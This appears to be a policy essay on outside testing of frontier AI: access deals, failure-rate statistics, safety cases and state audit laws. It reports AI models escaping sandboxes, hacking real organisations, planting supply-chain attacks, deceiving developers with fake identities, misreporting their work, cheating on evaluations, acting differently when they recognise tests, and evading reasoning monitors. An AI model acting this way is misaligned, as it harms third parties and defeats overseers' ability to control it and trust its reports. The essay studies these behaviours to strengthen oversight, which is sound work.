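Computing power limits what a tester can detect. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, a tester who can do only 100 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it at all, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. With agents, each run may last hours. Results also depend on the tools and software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. OpenAI acknowledges that the harness can change how a model uses tools and recovers from mistakes. A tester with a poor harness may conclude that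 a model cannot do something it does easily in the developer's own product.

OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the computing power for their tests. But a tester who depends on the developer for computing power may hesitate to annoy it. METR acknowledged this risk in one of its reports, saying that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

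The choice of tests can matter more than the budget. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which lets the developer decide what they examine. Under OpenAI's November agreement, METR sets its own priorities when it examines the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, but it cannot examine other runs. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A company could therefore pass all these assessments while breaking its published framework.

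### Testing by government agreement

Government testers get access to models through agreements with developers. In 2024, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the standards agency NIST that tests advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both work with CAISI and UK AISI.

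CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, is a good example of what such access can achieve. Early access gave the centre's experts time to understand how the system was built. In July 2025 they looked for weaknesses in the released product and found two new vulnerabilities. At first they thought neither was useful to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but further analysis showed they were wrong. They told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed both within one business day.

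This is OpenAI's account, though NIST has also said that the centre's work led to concrete security improvements. A tester with only a few days might well have stopped at the first, reassuring conclusion. Cooperation was also easy in this case, because a developer wants to know about a security flaw in its product and loses little by fixing it. Findings about whether a company's safety argument is sound are less welcome.

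British testers had more trouble getting access in autumn 2026. In a letter published that September, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The reported White House request to withhold new models from British testers came the same month. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

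UK AISI is probably the best-staffed government tester outside the United States, and its relations with the companies were good throughout. Yet its access to new models came into doubt for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Because the agreement was voluntary, UK AISI could not insist on access, and an American company that complied with a request to withhold it would have broken no British rule.

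### The promise of embedded evaluators

Companies make their own arrangements with private testers, and in September 2026 these looked set to become much more generous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to admit embedded evaluators, and he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on access, and the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

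Negotiations over the details were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators embedded at one company would carry its secrets to another. The remedies under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. The bar on simultaneous work seems a reasonable way to protect secrets, but having employees watch would make it difficult for an employee to speak frankly to an evaluator.

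Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports. But confidentiality clauses can restrict reports much as a veto would, because the information a developer considers most secret is often what a reader needs to judge the risk. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

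The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were better than this dispute suggested. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

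METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic said outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Evaluators in the lowest tier lack that freedom to publish. Anthropic also compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but those examiners answer to a regulator and aren't chosen by the banks.

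Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but in October the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more limited. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the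 outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach until the company fired him, called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Korbak has a grievance, but he also knows how OpenAI treated its last outside investigators. The company answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It may well do so. For now, assessors need permission to talk to most employees and cannot read their messages, so they don't have the access an employee ordinarily has.

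Testers' freedom to publish without company approval has already proved useful. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger of AI automating AI research, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, among other problems. A company with a right of approval could have softened that finding or delayed it until people had lost interest.

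### A minimum testability rule

A rule should let an inspector judge compliance from dates and documents, without having to decide whether access was "deep" or "meaningful". Several of the provisions below adapt proposals by Kalkar and colleagues, while *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting evaluations, also asks testers to disclose the resources they had and how they protected the integrity of the process. In plain words, the rule would have to say at least this:

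1. The developer gives a qualified outside tester access before it releases a covered model or starts using it widely inside the company, and again after any substantial change to the model or its tools.
2. Before testing, the tester files a plan that names the model version, the questions, the methods and the evidence it needs. If the developer objects to a request, it must offer an alternative, and a neutral arbiter decides between them by a fixed date.
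3. Every tester can use a version without refusals or filters, read its raw reasoning, and run it with the same tools that users or staff will have. Fine-tuning, internal activity, training records and private staff interviews follow if the plan shows that a question depends on them.
4. The tester has at least 20 business days, counted from the day its access works, and enough computing power to complete the plan. The clock stops while the tester waits for missing records.
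5. The tester meets set security and containment standards. The developer may keep the weights on its own machines.
6. The tester publishes without the developer's approval. The developer may redact only categories that the rule lists, and only within a fixed period. The tester says whether the redactions affect its conclusions, and an authority receives the full report.
7. The report lists everything the tester asked for and did not get. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid finding and never counts as a pass.
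8. The developer may not withdraw access, or refuse it next time, because it disliked a finding.

Developers would object most to the fourth provision, because a month is a long time when they are competing to release models. But they often use a model internally for weeks before release, and much of the testing could happen then. The sixth provision would be the hardest to write. If it let developers remove "trade secrets", they could cut almost anything about training. Limiting removals to customer data, legal advice, architecture and details that would help an attacker would keep most of the evidence on risk in the report.

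## How much can a test prove?

A tester might get everything on that list, including the month of testing time and the unfiltered model, and find nothing wrong. How reassuring that is depends on what kind of test it ran, how many separate situations it tried, and whether the model behaved during testing as it would have elsewhere.

### Can it, will it, and can it be stopped?

A capability test checks whether a model can do something, such as break into a company's network. A tendency test checks whether it will do something it was not asked to do or was told not to do. A safeguard test checks whether the protections around the model would stop it. A model passes any of these tests if the tester finds nothing that should hold up its release, but a pass means something different for each kind of test.

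Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI built as its hardest hacking exercise, is a capability test. The testers turned off the models' safeguards, gave them one objective and left them to work. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. One success would have been enough to prove that a model can do this under the test's conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove much less, because it may have needed only more time or better tools. A model passes a capability test when the tester can't get it to do the dangerous thing, so how reassuring a pass is depends on how hard the tester tried.

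OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra rested on tendency tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need to know exactly how often this would happen in public use to decide against a release. If the model had passed, OpenAI would have learned only that such behaviour was uncommon in the situations it had thought to test.

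A pass in a safeguard test shows only that the attacks used in the test failed. OpenAI, for example, tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the breach when it ran the replay, and agents in a recording can't change tactics in response to monitoring.

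A rule that requires "testing for cyber risk" should name the kind of test. Otherwise, a developer could choose whichever kind its model is most likely to pass.

### What a clean record says about rare failures

Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate matters. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n runs without a failure. When p is small, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than once in 100 runs. After 10,000 such runs, the bound is about once in 3,300.

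Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found three unauthorised intrusions into real organisations' systems, or roughly 1 in 47,000 runs. At that rate, even a test of 10,000 runs would produce only 0.21 intrusions on average, and would have about an 81 per cent chance (e^(−0.21)) of producing none. If the same rate held for an agent product that handled a million tasks a day, there would be about 21 intrusions a day.

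Three events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 228,000.

Ruling out much lower rates soon becomes unaffordable. A tester who wants to show that a model fails less than once in a million runs needs three million runs without a failure. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so three million runs of that length would cost about $500 million. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites a far stricter design target from aviation, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 340,000 years of continuous flight, but engineers can instead reason from how aircraft parts fail. Navaie doesn't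 propose the same number for AI, because it would be meaningless without base rates and well-defined types of failure, which nobody has.

#### Why the runs are not independent

The calculation above treats Anthropic's runs as independent, but they weren't. The intrusions followed a misconfiguration that left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A run with no connection could not have ended in an intrusion, however badly the model behaved. If only 3,000 of the 141,000 runs were connected (a hypothetical number), the rate among those runs would be 1 in 1,000. The figure of 1 in 47,000 therefore depends on both how the models tend to behave and how many runs were misconfigured. That makes it a poor predictor of intrusions on a customer's network, where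 an agent may well be online all day.

UK AISI's own incident in the summer shows a similar problem. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and documented 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and researchers traced them all to "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Dividing 19 by 122 to get 16 per cent therefore does not give a meaningful rate.

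Even in a well-run test, copies of one model share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations. A test of 100 tasks, each repeated 100 times, has 10,000 runs. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the standard survey correction for clustered samples divides the number of runs by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 200 independent runs and raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.03 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Testers should also report how many distinct tasks and set-ups they used, because the number of runs alone can make a test look fifty times larger than it was.

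### Four problems that more runs won't solve

#### The model may know that it is in a test

In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI examined how often a model's written reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested. Over one training run, this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test than when they were not.

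If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the size of the resulting error depends on how often it does so. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, the measured failure rate is 80 per cent of the true rate, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate is 5 per cent of the true rate. Estimates of recognition based on a model's written reasoning are probably too low, because that reasoning is often incomplete. Tests for the worst behaviour may also be the easiest to recognise, because an unguarded chance to do something terrible looks staged.

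UK AISI and OpenAI published nothing in 2026 that repeats that exact measurement, but some of their work from that year supports the same conclusion. In April, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a government laboratory finds it this hard to disguise a test, most evaluators will too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

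#### The score depends on the scorer

METR summarises what an AI agent can do as a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs. A law that required extra safeguards above 40 hours would cover the model under two of the three scoring methods.

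Scoring is hardest when a model cheats, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the tester counts a cheated solution as a success, the score overstates the model's skill at the intended task. Counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. Dropping the run leaves a score based only on tasks where the model didn't cheat, and these may not be typical. None of these methods is obviously right, so a testability norm should require testers to choose one before they see the results, and to publish the scores from the other two as well.

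#### A weak effort finds a weak model

A test can miss a capability if testers stop before drawing it out of the model. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the whole field appears to move. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. A tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures, and might have concluded that companies with good defences had little to worry about yet.

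Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that UK AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. Even after the models succeeded, the institute said its results showed only the minimum they could do. A developer that claims its model "cannot" do something should therefore state the time, tools and budget the testers gave the model.

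#### A simulated company is not a company

Some of Zero Energy's conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No security staff watched the range, and the testers had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up error also placed the models further inside the network than UK AISI intended. Other conditions may have made the task harder. No person steered the agents, and the network lacked the users and old systems that often give attackers a way in.

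Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He still told organisations to reassess their risks. That seems right, because a company can decide whether to replace an old server without knowing an exact probability. A regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale needs a more precise estimate, and the best way to get one is to vary the test conditions and see which ones affect the result. UK AISI plans to do some of this by starting future runs both inside and outside the network.

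### The Astra simulation

All of these problems affect how to read a tendency test that UK AISI published in September 2026. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the institute gave the model a security exercise in a simulation and recorded whether it attacked software outside the exercise's scope. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, Help Net Security reported. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

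The tests involved no live systems, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

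The result is good evidence that Astra had a tendency to exceed its limits in this kind of task, and that clearer instructions didn't remove it. A possible defence is that the reply left the decision to the model, but permission to use one's judgement in an exercise doesn't normally extend to attacking strangers, and agents that work unattended will often get no better answer. The rewritten instructions also make this defence much weaker.

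The result doesn't show that the released product attacks third parties in anything close to 29.2 per cent of its tasks, because most customers don't set it hacking exercises and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or behave better because it thinks it is being graded, so the figure could be too high or too low. The institute judged that the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

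The comparison between models also doesn't separate willingness from skill. Completing an attack takes both, so GPT-5.5's clean record may partly reflect inability. But UK AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models did. Some of these, such as posting from a fake account, take little skill, so greater capability probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

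OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. OpenAI also says that, across its alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both organisations could be reporting accurately, because the ranking may depend on the task. But if a rule said that no new model may be more likely than its predecessor to exceed its limits, Astra would pass on OpenAI's results and fail on the outside ones. Such a rule has to specify the test in advance, or at least require the developer to publish conflicting results side by side. OpenAI described the outside findings in its system card but, Socket complains, left them out of its launch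 announcement.

### Can any behavioural test show that a model has no hidden aims?

A better tester could reduce most of the problems described so far. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing is enough to verify some safety claims. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will stay under control, and evaluators mostly look for it by observing what models do. But evaluators can't detect a hidden objective this way if the model behaves the same way during testing as a model that never had one.

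They call assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for measuring bias or robustness and for showing that a capability is present, but they object to using such tests to claim that a capability is absent.

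The paper also examines 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. For each, it compares the access outside evaluators would seem to need to produce the required evidence with the access they routinely get. California's SB 53 receives the worst rating. That seems harsh for a law that mostly requires developers to describe what they do. Seth and Sankarapu concede that their ratings are partly a matter of judgement, but their logical point doesn't depend on the ratings.

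How much a passed test proves depends on how well models can hide. Enough testing will eventually expose a model that slips up now and then, but not one that hides perfectly. Suppose a tester initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim. If a model with such an aim would pass the tests 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the tester's estimate only to about 9 per cent. If it would pass 5 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about half a per cent. Behavioural tests therefore cannot verify with certainty that a model has no hidden aim, but they can provide strong evidence that it is not a clumsy deceiver. Nobody knows which of these pass rates is closer to the truth, and the true rate presumably rises as models improve.

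In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues had gone further, concluding that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods towards a goal, and should control the resources needed to build them. They reasoned that testing such an agent is dangerous if it gets a real opportunity to escape or seize control. If the opportunity is fake, the agent may recognise this and behave well until it gets a real one, so the test is uninformative.

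Events in 2026 fit parts of this argument. Several hacking evaluations were dangerous because they reached real organisations, and there is a worry that tests are uninformative when a model can tell it is in a simulation. But the Astra simulation was both fairly safe and fairly informative. Astra may have picked up signs that it was in a simulation, but it still attacked in more than a quarter of runs. Cohen and colleagues were writing about more capable agents, so this result doesn't refute them. It does show that testers don't yet fully face the choice between dangerous and uninformative tests, and that they should make the most of the time before they do. It would be a bad sign if a much more capable successor never attacked in the same simulation and nobody could explain why.

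### Evidence from inside the model and from use

One reply to both papers is to examine the model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on this activity, for example to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In another experiment, teams searched a model for a hidden objective without knowing what it was, and those with interpretability tools did substantially better than a team that lacked access to the data.

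When deception is rare, even a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will mostly flag honest responses. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Its flags can help decide which transcripts a person should read first, but a flag alone doesn't prove deception.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would combine three kinds of internal evidence about a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons:

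- a probe that predicts, from internal activity, when the model will treat a request as one to refuse;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones the refusal depends on;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the mechanism arose from that training.

An outside verifier would repeat each step on secure hardware, compare the results with minimum scores set beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the replication failed. According to the paper, probes and small versions of the second experiment are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Regulators worry most about the largest models, but the paper says the full set is still out of reach for those above about 400 billion.

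The strongest objection, which Seth and Sankarapu raise themselves, is that this might replace one fragile assurance with another. A probe can work for reasons unrelated to safety, and a developer could train a model to produce activity that probes judge to be safe. Using several methods makes gaming harder but doesn't rule it out. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims, which is more honest than accepting weaker evidence for the same claims.

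Monitoring after release addresses the shortage of runs. Customers will put a popular model through more situations in a day than testers can in a month, and those situations are real. The rule for rare failures still applies, with a correction for what the monitor misses. If the monitor catches a fraction d of failures and detects none in n independent runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n × d), so a monitor that catches half of failures doubles the bound. OpenAI has found that Astra-class models can evade its monitoring of their reasoning when told to try, so d is less than 1. A monitor may also catch a serious failure in public use only after the harm has happened. Expanding access in stages, from the sandbox to a few staff and then to more users, limits the harm while the record grows.

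### How a safety case combines the evidence

No single source of evidence is strong enough, so developers have started to write safety cases. These have a history in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Buhl, Sett and colleagues made an early proposal to apply them to AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The developer starts with one overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A reader who disagrees can then point to the claim that fails.

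Apollo's assessment inside OpenAI, which OpenAI says will complement its safety cases, shows how the claims depend on each other. As thezvi reports, Apollo will examine four:

- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers;
- strong evaluations do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

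None of the four claims is enough to make the case alone. The third depends on the fourth, because a log that shows no attempts is weak evidence if OpenAI couldn't have detected them. The second is weak if the model recognises when it is being tested, but less so if the first is well supported, since a model that never had a reason to learn deception is less likely to be deceptive.

Combining evidence can also create false confidence. Suppose a developer has three layers of protection and each fails 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But if a single cause, such as a shared configuration error, defeats all three once in a thousand times, the overall risk is about a thousand times higher than the estimate in a safety case that assumes independence. A good safety case lists the shared causes that could defeat several layers at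 once, and reviewers should look for those first.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines set out what a safety case should contain before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. They cover containment, monitoring and training for alignment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and keep agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also measure how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. This is a sensible response to the evidence on test awareness, since recognition is a reason to distrust the other results. Its effect depends on where a developer sets the threshold and whether the developer keeps to it when a run is expensive.

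Several senior managers would review each case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The managers in charge would answer for the case in their performance reviews. By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the field "miles ahead" of where it was.

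The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still lack a case for internal use or release. On 30 November OpenAI suggested a much broader version, in which all leading developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says the company wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity doesn't depend on an agent's tools or time limit, so it avoids some of the difficulty of drawing out a model's capabilities. But it is almost no help in predicting what a model will do, so developers would still need the other evidence.

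An inspector could check whether a safety case existed before the run continued, whether every claim in it has evidence attached, and whether the developer paused when a result crossed a threshold, but could not tell from these checks whether the case is correct. Incidents test the argument itself. In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. Any case that relied on isolation alone would have failed, but one that also relied on monitoring would have had some support, because the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Before the run resumes after such an incident, the developer should have to say which claim was false and what it has changed.

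## Who should do the testing, and who should pay?

Whoever judges whether a safety case is correct needs the skill to follow its argument and the freedom to reject it. So far, frontier developers have mostly chosen who does this. Lawmakers could let developers keep choosing, or they could give the work to a government institute, state-licensed private bodies, or a body run by the industry.

### Four possible testers

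A government institute doesn't depend on developers for funding, so it can risk displeasing them. It can also draw on classified information about weapons and attackers. UK AISI has shown that a state can recruit people skilled enough to find real faults in frontier models, but governments often cap salaries and cut budgets. An institute's speed and access depend on its legal powers, as UK AISI's difficulties in autumn 2026 showed.

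Private bodies can pay market salaries, and a state can license several of them with different specialisms. It can also revoke a careless tester's licence. But more organisations would then hold developers' secrets, so the licence has to cover security as well as skill. A licensed tester is still not independent if the developer chooses and pays it.

A tester that the developer chooses can usually start soonest and see the most, because the company already trusts it. METR got its access to Anthropic this way, although according to NPR it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees beyond free use of their products. Few testers can be that selective. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

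A body run by the industry could compare companies, and its members' staff are as skilled as anyone. But the companies it judges would control its budget. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta tried to solve this problem for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, meant to last six years, and trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, may be a better model, because it takes money from both the motor industry and the US government and keeps its reviewers separate from its sponsors. An industry body organised like this could develop shared test methods, but it would be a poor judge of its own members.

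### What the laws require

American legislators have mostly favoured licensed private assessors, which they call independent verification organisations (IVOs). As Kalkar and colleagues describe the model, a designating body decides which organisations qualify and for what work, since a firm that can assess an AI tutor may know nothing about hacking. The IVO then examines one version of a system, set up for a specific use, against criteria that others have set. Its finding covers only that version and use, so a substantial update calls for a new assessment. The designating body later inspects some of the IVO's work and can revoke the IVO's status.

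California adopted part of this model in September 2026. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. But the law does not require any developer to engage an IVO.

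An early version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a reason to volunteer. If a model had a valid certificate when it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change removed the main reason to seek certification, but also the reason to look for the most lenient certifier. That was probably the right trade-off, because test methods are still so unsettled.

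A companion law regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit must first join a public register. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work or use anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and they must list any gaps in the evidence or access they had. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job at the company while they are taking part in the audit, but it omits an earlier draft's ban on joining the company for 12 months afterwards. An auditor who hopes to work there can therefore be lenient during the audit and apply once it ends.

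The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the 2025 version of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described that version as preparation in case the law later requires audits.

Illinois has already enacted a law requiring independent audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that SB 315 passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, and the governor signed it in July 2026. The law uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each year from January 2028, every large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains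 each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues read it as covering all the developer's obligations under the law. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, reads it as covering only the section on safety frameworks. If DLA Piper is right, an auditor would check whether a developer secured its model weights as promised, but might not check whether it reported incidents on time.

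On either reading, the audit would check only compliance, so a developer with a weak framework could pass and still release a dangerous model. But an Illinois auditor would at least have to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, which none of OpenAI's four assessors will do.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which up to five approved IVOs assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Taking part is voluntary, but Kalkar and colleagues report that a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further than Illinois by requiring very large developers to be assessed every six months.

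| | Status | Must a developer be assessed? | Who decides which assessors qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No | Auditors register with the same agency from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No licensing body; the law sets conditions on competence and conflicts of interest |
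| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, every six months, if it passes | Department of Commerce |

Illinois is therefore the only one of these states that requires frontier developers to be assessed, but the assessors they hire will not need a designation from anyone. California will designate assessors, though nobody has to hire them. Illinois could fill the gap in its own rules by accepting only assessors designated by California or an equivalent scheme.

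### When the assessed company pays

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. California lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as no payment depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. If an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten years, an honest bad report in the first year puts $9 million of future fees at risk.

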